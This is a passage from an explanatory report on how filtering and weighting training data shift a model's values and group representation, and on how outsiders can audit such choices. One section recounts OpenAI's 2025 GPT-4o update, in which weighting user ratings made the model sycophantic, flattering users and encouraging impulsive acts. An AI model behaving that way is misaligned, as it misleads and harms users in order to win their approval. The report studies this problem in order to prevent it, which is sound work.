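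The review gathers arguments and examples but doesn't estimate how often majority votes go wrong. The 14% figure can also support the opposite view, since 86% of the decisions stayed the same whichever jury made them.

The argument for cleaning is that some disagreement is error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates errors from differences of belief, much as Xu and colleagues do, and recommends fixing the causes of the errors and recording the differences. Both can occur in the same task. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), which studies how people interpret the unstated link between two pieces of text, notes that some varying labels are misreadings. It describes earlier work that asked annotators to explain their labels, to separate misreadings from real differences of view.

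Statistics can also help distinguish random clicking from differing interpretations. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides variation in labels into three parts: how hard the example is for everyone, how each annotator leans in general, and how particular annotators respond to particular examples. Differing interpretations should produce a stable pattern in the third part, unlike random clicking. In the paper's case study, where annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, most of the disagreement was systematic.

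This analysis needs several labels per example and several examples per annotator. As Xu and colleagues point out, major public preference datasets have either one annotator per example or a single merged label. A developer who collects new data should therefore keep the individual votes, even if the first training run uses only the majority label. It also helps to ask dissenters on about 100 disputed examples to explain their choice, without telling them they were outvoted. If an explanation fits the instructions, the label reflects the annotator's view. If the annotator misread the prompt or can't give a reason, the developer can treat the label as an error.

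### How selection changes a group's share

Suppose group A supplies 800 examples and group B supplies 200. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 0 for A and −0.5 for B. A cut-off at 0.5 keeps 30.9% of A's examples and 15.9% of B's, or about 247 and 32 examples. B's share of the data falls from 20% to 11.4%.

The table compares cut-offs with exponential weights that have a similar effective sample size. The figures are averages for large datasets, so the figures for a single set of 1,000 examples would differ somewhat, especially in the last two rows.

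| Rule | Effective sample size | B's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1,000 | 20% |
| Cut-off at −0.5 | 653 | 15.3% |
| exp(score/1.55) | 651 | 15.3% |
| Cut-off at 0.5 | 279 | 11.4% |
| exp(score/0.9) | 281 | 12.5% |
| Cut-off at 2.06 | 17 | 6.2% |
| exp(score/0.5) | 17 | 8.4% |

At the same effective sample size, weighting leaves B with at most a slightly larger share than a cut-off does. The strength of selection affects B's share much more. A developer who replaced the cut-off at 0.5 with weights at β = 0.5, hoping to keep every view represented, would reduce B's share from 11.4% to 8.4%.

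Weighting by advantage closes the gap only if the two groups answer different prompts. If they answer the same prompts, B's responses stay half a point behind.

Unlike exponential weighting, a filter can remove a view entirely. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 examples express a particular view, and all of them score −1. The cut-off at 0.5 deletes all 20. Exponential weighting at β = 0.9 reduces their share of the total weight from 2% to about 0.4%. At β = 0.5 their share is about 0.04%, which does very little to protect the view in practice.

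Neither rule can add a view that was never in the data. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. People's preferences varied widely along two scales, from traditional to secular values and from economic and physical security to self-expression. The models' English answers were almost all secular and favoured self-expression, and they covered only 41% of people's preferences.

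Annotators for preference datasets usually choose among a few answers written by models. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values, and only 30% included one that emphasized security. In the other sets, annotators with those values had no answer that reflected them. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in one go raised the figures to 60% and 53%. A developer should therefore check the range of candidate answers before collecting votes.

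### From shares of the data to the model's answers

B's share of the data matters only if it affects what the model says. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* with multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept questions on which the two groups' most common answers differed, and built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They trained on half of the questions, each in 25 different wordings, and used the other half only in the test.

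They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All training began with SFT, and some continued with DPO, GRPO, or both. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic and the model sided with Democrats 85% of the time, it had exaggerated the majority by 15 points. The table averages this exaggeration over the three models, the three comparisons and all uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%.

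| Training | Covered questions | Range across models and comparisons | Questions not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | +13.2 to +17.3 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | +13.6 to +18.0 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | +1.1 to +15.2 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | +0.2 to +8.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −5.7 to +17.6 | −8.8 |

On this scale, a model that always gave the larger group's answer would score +25, and one that split its answers evenly whatever the mixture would score −25. The negative figures in the last column therefore mean that the models still favoured the majority on new questions, but less strongly than the training data did.

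Some of the exaggeration comes from the way the researchers counted answers. They recorded only the option to which the model gave the highest probability, so a model that had learned a 60–40 split perfectly would give the majority's answer every time. When they used the full probabilities instead, the exaggeration shrank for every kind of training, most of all for SFT, but it didn't disappear. A chatbot that samples its answers at random should therefore exaggerate less than the table suggests. Training models to reason before answering also brought the results close to the mixture in the data.

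Liu and colleagues then tried to remove a preference a model had already learned. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data removed it for all 11 starting points they tested. DPO on balanced data left most of the preference in place, and a strong preference disappeared only when the new data clearly favoured the other group. For some starting points, no mixture worked if the training included GRPO. A developer who finds that selection has skewed the demonstrations should therefore rebalance them and repeat SFT rather than rely on later stages to correct the problem.

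Removing every political example from the training data would not guarantee a neutral model. When a model with a learned political, educational or religious leaning answered 5,000 maths, knowledge or common-sense questions, smaller models trained on those answers picked up some of that leaning. This matters for any developer who trains on another model's responses.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points during ordinary fine-tuning on public datasets, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change in the answers happened during SFT, often very early. On immigration, SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the neutral share of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points. SFT on Alpaca, a set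 of machine-written instructions and responses, raised the supportive share by 15 points and barely changed the neutral share. The datasets lean the same way, with about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive.

Neither dataset's creators set out to teach opinions on immigration. If a developer filtered a mixture of the two for quality and the scorer gave higher scores to one source's style, the filtering would change the model's politics.

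Preference training on UltraFeedback and Anthropic-HH changed the answers much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the change as minimal, although one method, SimPO, raised the supportive share on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses usually differ in style but express similar values. They also built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. On these pairs, DPO raised the supportive share on immigration by 53 points, while PPO, which they had set up to stay close to the SFT model, had almost no effect. The choice of preference pairs can therefore strongly affect a model's values, but only when the two responses in a pair express different values.

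Neither study compared filtering with weighting. The loss is a weighted sum over examples, so the results on mixtures should also apply roughly to shares of weight. This is an inference from the formula, so a developer should test it by surveying models trained with each method.

### What happened when user ratings counted for more

A scorer often combines several signals, and the balance between them is also a choice of values. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which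 had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that an honest response scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up 80% of the combined score, the honest response wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If the two measures count equally, the flattering response wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The flattering response wins whenever user approval makes up more than about 43% of the combined score. This can happen even if every rating is accurate, because the users did prefer the flattering response.

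OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

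This is one company's early assessment of its own mistake. The company lists several possible causes, including changes to memory and newer data, and doesn't say how much weight it gave the ratings. The update also used reinforcement learning on new responses, so it isn't a test of weighting a fixed dataset. But a developer who filters or weights data by users' votes faces the same risk, and should check whether the highest-scoring responses agree with the user more often than the rest do.

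### How to check and correct the shares

The check compares the data before and after selection, and then looks at the model:

1. **Choose the groups and viewpoints.** Use what annotators and authors have said about themselves, along with language, region and topic. For contested questions, classify each response as supporting, neutral or opposed, and have people verify a sample.
2. **Compare shares.** Add up the weight of each group and viewpoint under equal weights and again under the chosen rule. Repeat this within each topic, because a steady overall share can hide a large loss on one subject.
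3. **Test the scorer on matched text.** *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) adds a statement such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" before the same response and compares the rewards. A developer can do the same with one answer written in two dialects.
4. **Set floors or separate thresholds** for groups that lose too much.
5. **Survey the trained model.**

Small groups need care in step 2, because a filter that keeps 28% of all examples could easily keep anywhere from two to nine examples from a group of 20 by chance. Collecting personal details also raises privacy concerns. Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking authors' demographics on a large scale would be invasive surveillance, so it is better to ask annotators for consent and report only totals.

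In the two-group example, separate cut-offs of 0.59 for A and 0.09 for B would keep 28% of each group. The filtered dataset would be the same size as with a single cut-off, and B would keep its 20% share. The average score of the selected examples would fall only from 1.13 to 1.11, so quality would drop very little even if B's examples really are worse. If they are as good as A's and the scorer underrates them by 0.5, separate cut-offs would raise the true average quality from 1.18 to 1.21.

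With exponential weights at β = 0.9, multiplying each of B's weights by 1.74 has the same effect on B's share and raises the effective sample size from 281 to 291.

A floor is a milder correction. If the developer requires every group to keep at least 80% of its original share, B needs 16% of the filtered data, which means keeping its 45 best examples instead of 32. The developer should remove confirmed errors and spam first, since otherwise some may have to be put back to meet the floor. A floor for a group doesn't protect minorities within that group, which is why step 1 includes viewpoints.

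Floors preserve the original shares, which may themselves be unfair. If only 2% of annotators come from a country that supplies 20% of users, a floor at 80% of the original share guarantees that country only 1.6%. Zhang and colleagues addressed this during recruitment by collecting samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries. Not every view deserves a floor. A developer may reasonably exclude answers that recommend cruelty, but should record this as a decision about values rather than leave it to a quality score.

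The survey should include questions on topics both inside and outside the training data. The developer should sample several answers to each question, because a model's single most likely answer can overstate how common the majority view is. Bhatia and colleagues sampled five. As in the pilot, the developer should compare the model with a second one trained on all the data with equal weights.

The developer also needs a target to compare the model's answers with, such as the answers of a representative sample of users. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), in its review of work on disagreement, mentions the Manhattan distance as one measure of the gap. It is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If 60% of users support a policy, 30% are neutral and 10% oppose it, while the model's answers split 80%, 20% and 0%, the distance is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the model trained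 on all the data has a distance of 0.2, selection has doubled the gap, and the developer should loosen the rule or raise the floors and train again.

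## Keeping a record that an outsider can audit

Someone outside the company can repeat checks like these only if the developer has kept the right records. For any training example, an auditor will want to know whether the developer used it, how much weight it got and why, and whether the model would be different without it.

A filter leaves a list of kept and dropped examples, which shows both which examples were used and how much each counted, because every kept example counts once per pass through the data. A table of fixed weights gives the same information. The scores and the rule's settings explain why an example counted. No rule leaves a record that shows whether the model would differ without a given example, so an auditor would have to estimate that or train the model again without it.

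A dropped example may still have affected the model. In PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li trained the reward-gap filter's reward models on the same labels that the filter then checked, so each dropped pair influenced which other pairs were kept.

### What to write down

The record should let a stranger recompute every weight. It needs:

1. The dataset as it stood before selection, with a version number and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file).
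2. An identifier for each example, with its source, topic and a pseudonym for the annotator.
3. The exact version of the scorer, including the prompt if it is a language model acting as judge.
4. The raw scores, before any rescaling.
5. The cut-off or weight function, the temperature, the cap and the method of normalizing.
6. A reason for every exclusion, including duplicates, spam and examples that the scorer failed to score.
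7. The random seeds.
8. How often training used each example, and its cumulative weight, meaning its weight added up over every use.
9. Total weight by source, annotator and group.

The next table shows entries for response D from the earlier five-response example, assuming three passes through the data. The normalized weights average 1 across the five responses.

| Field | Threshold filter | Instance weight | Advantage weight |
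|---|---|---|---|
| Data and scorer versions | data v1, scorer v3 | data v1, scorer v3 | data v1, scorer v3 |
| Raw score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rule | keep above 0.55 | exp(score/0.25) | advantage, if positive |
| Expected reward | not used | not used | 0.20, value network v2 |
| Weight before normalizing | 0 | 7.39 | 0.30 |
| Weight after normalizing | 0 | 0.45 | 2.50 |
| Cap of 10 applied | no | no | no |
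| Times used | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Cumulative weight | 0 | 1.36 | 7.50 |
| Share of total weight | 0% | 9% | 50% |

An auditor can check the arithmetic in each entry. For the instance weight, exp(0.50/0.25) is 7.39, and dividing that by the average weight of 16.35 gives 0.45. If the numbers don't match, the developer changed something without recording it.

If the developer estimates the expected reward from other responses to the same prompt, the entry should list those responses and their rewards. If training samples examples at random in proportion to their advantage, as A-LoL does, the entry should record how many times the example was actually drawn. If the method uses importance ratios, the entry should include those too.

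### Weights that change during training

Some methods recompute weights from the current model, so the final weights may not reflect those used over the whole run. In the DRIVE case described earlier, the easy example started with 20 times the weight of the hard one and ended with one-twentieth of it. If the weights change steadily and have a constant sum, both examples receive the same total weight over the run. An auditor who saw only the last checkpoint would conclude that the hard example had dominated training.

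Logging the weight given to each training example takes little storage. For 100,000 examples and three passes, at four bytes per weight, the log takes 1.2 megabytes. Logging a weight for each token instead takes about 360 megabytes if the responses average 300 tokens. One saved copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes. It makes sense to log all the example or token weights but save only a few copies of the model, which an auditor can use to recompute some of the weights and compare them with the log.

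For preference pairs, even a complete table of weights doesn't show how strongly each pair affected the model, because DPO also scales each update by 1 − σ(gap), which changes during training. The developer should therefore log the gap beside the weight.

### Finding concentrated influence

A quick test is to sort the examples by cumulative weight and calculate the share of the total weight held by the top 1%. That share is 1% with equal weights and 2% with a filter that keeps half the data. With exponential weights on normally distributed scores, it is 3.4% at a temperature of 2, 9% at 1 and 37% at 0.5. When the share is that high, people should read a sample of the top 1% before trusting the model.

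The formula for effective sample size also works for annotators, using each annotator's total weight. Suppose 50 annotators contributed equally, but after weighting, one holds 20% of the weight and the others share the rest equally. The formula gives 18.8, so the weighted data has about as much annotator diversity as if 19 people had contributed equally.

Ranking examples individually misses influence spread across near-duplicates. In a dataset of 10,000 equally weighted examples, 300 versions of one answer hold 3% of the total weight, though each version holds only 0.01%. The auditor should also rank groups of near-duplicates.

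### Recording the reasons for a label

A score of 0.50 doesn't explain much if nobody can say how the scorer arrived at it. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) presents preference labels whose reasons an outsider can follow. The preference pairs concern whether a model should answer or refuse a request. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fills in a topic and nine yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the prompt asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight hand-written rules turn these attributes into one of five verdicts on each response, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts decides which response is preferred.

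For instance, if a prompt on a sensitive topic asks for a method, the rules classify a refusal as justified and a substantive answer as harmful, so the refusal becomes the preferred response. The record contains the attributes, the rule that applied and both verdicts. It also includes the reason why any pair received no label.

Lyu and Rahmani rebuilt all 465 of their training labels and all 16 exclusions from these stored values, without running the language model again. Eleven of the excluded pairs were ties, and the other five each had at least one response that no rule covered. Storing the attributes matters because a language model may give different output when it runs again. They also used a solver, a program that checks logical statements, to prove that rules with different verdicts can never apply to the same response.

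On a separate set of 200 prompts annotated by six people, the language model produced valid output for 192. All eight failures came from the 22 prompts marked as harmful and about self-harm. The model refused or suggested seeking help instead of filling in the attributes. A developer who dropped these failures without logging them would report a 96% success rate while losing more than a third of that group.

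Valid output was often inaccurate too. When judging whether a prompt asked for explicit steps, the model matched the most common human answer 76% of the time. In all 43 errors, it reported a request for steps when the most common human answer was that there was none. One such error can reverse a label. Suppose a student asks, for a class, why some chemical reactions are dangerous. If the model records this as a request for steps, the rules count a useful answer as harmful and a refusal as justified. The record will then reproduce the wrong preference every time. When Lyu and Rahmani had two other language models fill in the prompt attributes, 12% of the labels were reversed or disappeared with one model and 15% with the other.

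The record lets a critic point to the exact attribute or rule in dispute, which a score alone doesn't. Lyu and Rahmani didn't test whether human auditors find more errors when they have the record. The approach also depends on writing the policy as rules, which is easier for refusals than for qualities such as tact.

### Estimating what an example did

Influence functions estimate an example's effect without retraining. They start from the trained model and calculate what would happen if the example had slightly more weight. The example's gradient shows which way the parameters would be pushed, and the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves, determines how far they would move in each direction. Comparing this movement with the gradient of the loss on a validation set gives the predicted change in that loss:

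influence = −(validation gradient) · H⁻¹ · (example gradient)

where H is the Hessian. A positive value means that more weight on the example would make the validation loss worse.

Influence is measured per unit of weight, so removing an example with weight w changes the validation loss by about −w × influence. Suppose response D has an influence of 0.002. Removing it would lower the loss by about 0.0009 at its instance weight of 0.45, and by about 0.005 at its advantage weight of 2.5. In practice, the two rules would produce different models, and D's influence would differ between them. The filter already excludes D, but the same formula can estimate the effect of adding it if the developer kept the text.

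In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used this method to look for biased labels. They made two versions of a set of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, one with 6.56% of the labels flipped to favour longer responses and one with 4.17% flipped to favour sycophantic ones. They trained a reward model on each version and calculated every pair's influence on a validation set chosen to expose the bias. The set for length bias held 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was both helpful and short.

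Accuracy here is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while the other scoring methods reached about 0.6. Influence functions also detected more flipped labels than GPT-4o at the same false-alarm rate.

An AUC of 0.80 is good enough to choose which pairs people should read, but not to delete pairs automatically. If the scores of flipped and unflipped pairs follow normal distributions with the same spread, flagging the top 10% would catch about 41% of the length-biased flips, but roughly 73% of the flagged pairs would be unflipped. In the test on the original human labels, people judged 47 of the 100 pairs that the length test ranked as most harmful to be mislabeled, compared with 13 in a random 100, but they judged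 38 to be correct and the other 15 to be ties. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), however, uses influence as a filter and reports that this produced stronger reward models.

The results depend heavily on the validation set. As few as 50 pairs were enough, but when Min and colleagues took the pairs from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC fell to 0.620. The auditor also has to suspect a particular bias to build a set that exposes it. The method requires a moderate amount of computation. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which let them process 100,000 pairs in about 11 hours. The influence calculation then took 92 seconds.

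### Retraining without the example

Retraining is the stronger test because it shows what happens when the example is missing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) treats influence as the model's response to extra weight on an example, not as a direct prediction of retraining without it. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), two large sources of error are the assumptions that retraining would start from the finished model and that the original training had fully converged.

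Influence functions also estimate a group's effect by adding up the effects of its individual examples, which can be badly wrong. If the model learns the same habit from 200 near-copies, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so the 200 estimates may add up to very little even though removing all 200 could eliminate the habit.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked three versions of the method by retraining small GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data. On average, the examples ranked as influential were relevant to the behaviour under study, but they didn't always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. The examples that most influenced a biased answer may therefore not look biased to an auditor.

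Two retraining runs on identical data differ by chance. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows that the effect of removing a single example can be measured, but only with a very large number of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the standard deviation between seeds, a developer needs about 63 runs with the example and 63 without it. For an effect a tenth as large as the standard deviation, the developer needs about 1,570 of each.

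Testing groups of examples, such as everything from one annotator or the top 1% by weight, is therefore more practical. Lyu and Rahmani were able to detect the effect of relabeling a group of 65 pairs. They trained Gemma-4-12B-it with DPO on the same 465 pairs under the old and new labels, using five seeds for each set. The new labels lowered the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.2). The refusal rate on toxic prompts did not change detectably. The experiment shows that those 65 labels affected the model's behavior, but it can't show which version of them was right.

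A group test needs a control in which the developer removes random examples with the same total weight, because any loss of data may change the model. The developer must also choose whether to keep the remaining weights fixed or recompute them. Suppose four responses to a prompt have rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and each one's expected reward is the average of the others. The response with a reward of 0.4 has an advantage of −0.13, so a filter that keeps only positive advantages drops it. If the developer removes the best response and recomputes, the 0.4 response's advantage rises to 0.05 and it enters the training set. Keeping the weights fixed avoids such changes and isolates the effect of the removed response, while recomputing them shows what would have happened if the developer had never collected that response.

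### Are filters easier to audit?

Filtering is arguably easier for an outsider to audit than weighting. A filter either keeps or discards each example, and anyone can check that decision by comparing the example's score with the cut-off. The filtered dataset is an ordinary file, so an outsider can retrain on it with standard software, without the developer's modified training program. People can also read the discarded examples and say whether they would have kept them, but few could say whether an example deserved a weight of 0.45 or 0.6.

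But a simple cut-off doesn't make the scorer any easier to understand. If a reward model with several billion parameters produced the score, the auditor can confirm that 0.50 is below the 0.55 cut-off and still not know why the response scored 0.50. Weighting has the same problem, so an opaque scorer removes much of the filter's advantage without making weighting any easier to audit.

The more serious objection is that filtering makes it easy to destroy evidence. Once the filtered dataset exists, the developer no longer needs the rest and may delete it to save space or protect privacy. A hash can prove that a file is unchanged only if the file still exists. A weighted run needs every example until training ends, so low-weight examples are more likely to be kept. Monarch Initiative's *Subset*, part of a schema for documenting datasets, includes a question about whether the raw data were saved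 along with the cleaned data. If the developer can't keep everything, a random sample of the discarded examples is still useful. If a sample of 1,000 contains no examples on some topic, that topic almost certainly made up less than about 0.3% of what the filter removed.

On balance, a fixed filter is the easiest rule to audit, as long as the discarded examples are saved. A table of fixed weights is almost as easy, since a fixed filter is a table of weights that are all one or zero. Both are much easier to audit than a rule that changes during training, such as the TailSFT filter.

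### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. It covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so it includes human preference data. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the requirement with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

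The template would not reveal a threshold or a weight. According to the notice, it protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data", and companies don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. A company that used only part of a large public dataset must describe in general terms how it selected that part. The section on removing illegal content explicitly excludes data selection meant to make the model more capable.

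OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives an outsider little to audit. It describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" and mentions data created by OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals. It names no quality scorer and gives no cut-offs, weights or share of data removed. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers in Ireland, gives this summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The researchers found 80 summaries in all, but found none for another 46 models that they think need one.

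Companies must also prepare technical documentation that they don't have to publish. The AI Act's *Annex XI* requires it to cover curation methods such as filtering, how the company obtained and selected the data, and what the model is designed to optimize for. For models that pose systemic risk, the documentation must also describe in detail any adaptations, such as alignment and fine-tuning.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies may choose to sign, turns the basic requirements into a form:

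| Item on the form | Suggested length | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Data curation methods | 300 words | authorities and companies building on the model |
| How the company obtained, selected and annotated data | 300 words | authorities |
| Main steps and design choices in training | 400 words | authorities |
| Reasons for the key design choices | 200 words | authorities |
| Measures against identifiable biases | 200 words | authorities |

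A filter would belong under curation, and a weight function could appear under the design of training. A general description is enough in both places, so a company could complete the form without giving any thresholds or weights. Authorities see the form only when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, requests it. A company that becomes a model's provider by fine-tuning it must document only its own changes, which would include its selection rule.

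The AI Office can request additional information it needs to do its job, which could include cut-offs, weights or exclusion lists. Companies that sign the code agree to keep old versions of the form for ten years after a model goes on the market. That commitment doesn't cover the record of individual examples behind the form, so a company that deletes the record may have nothing to hand over.
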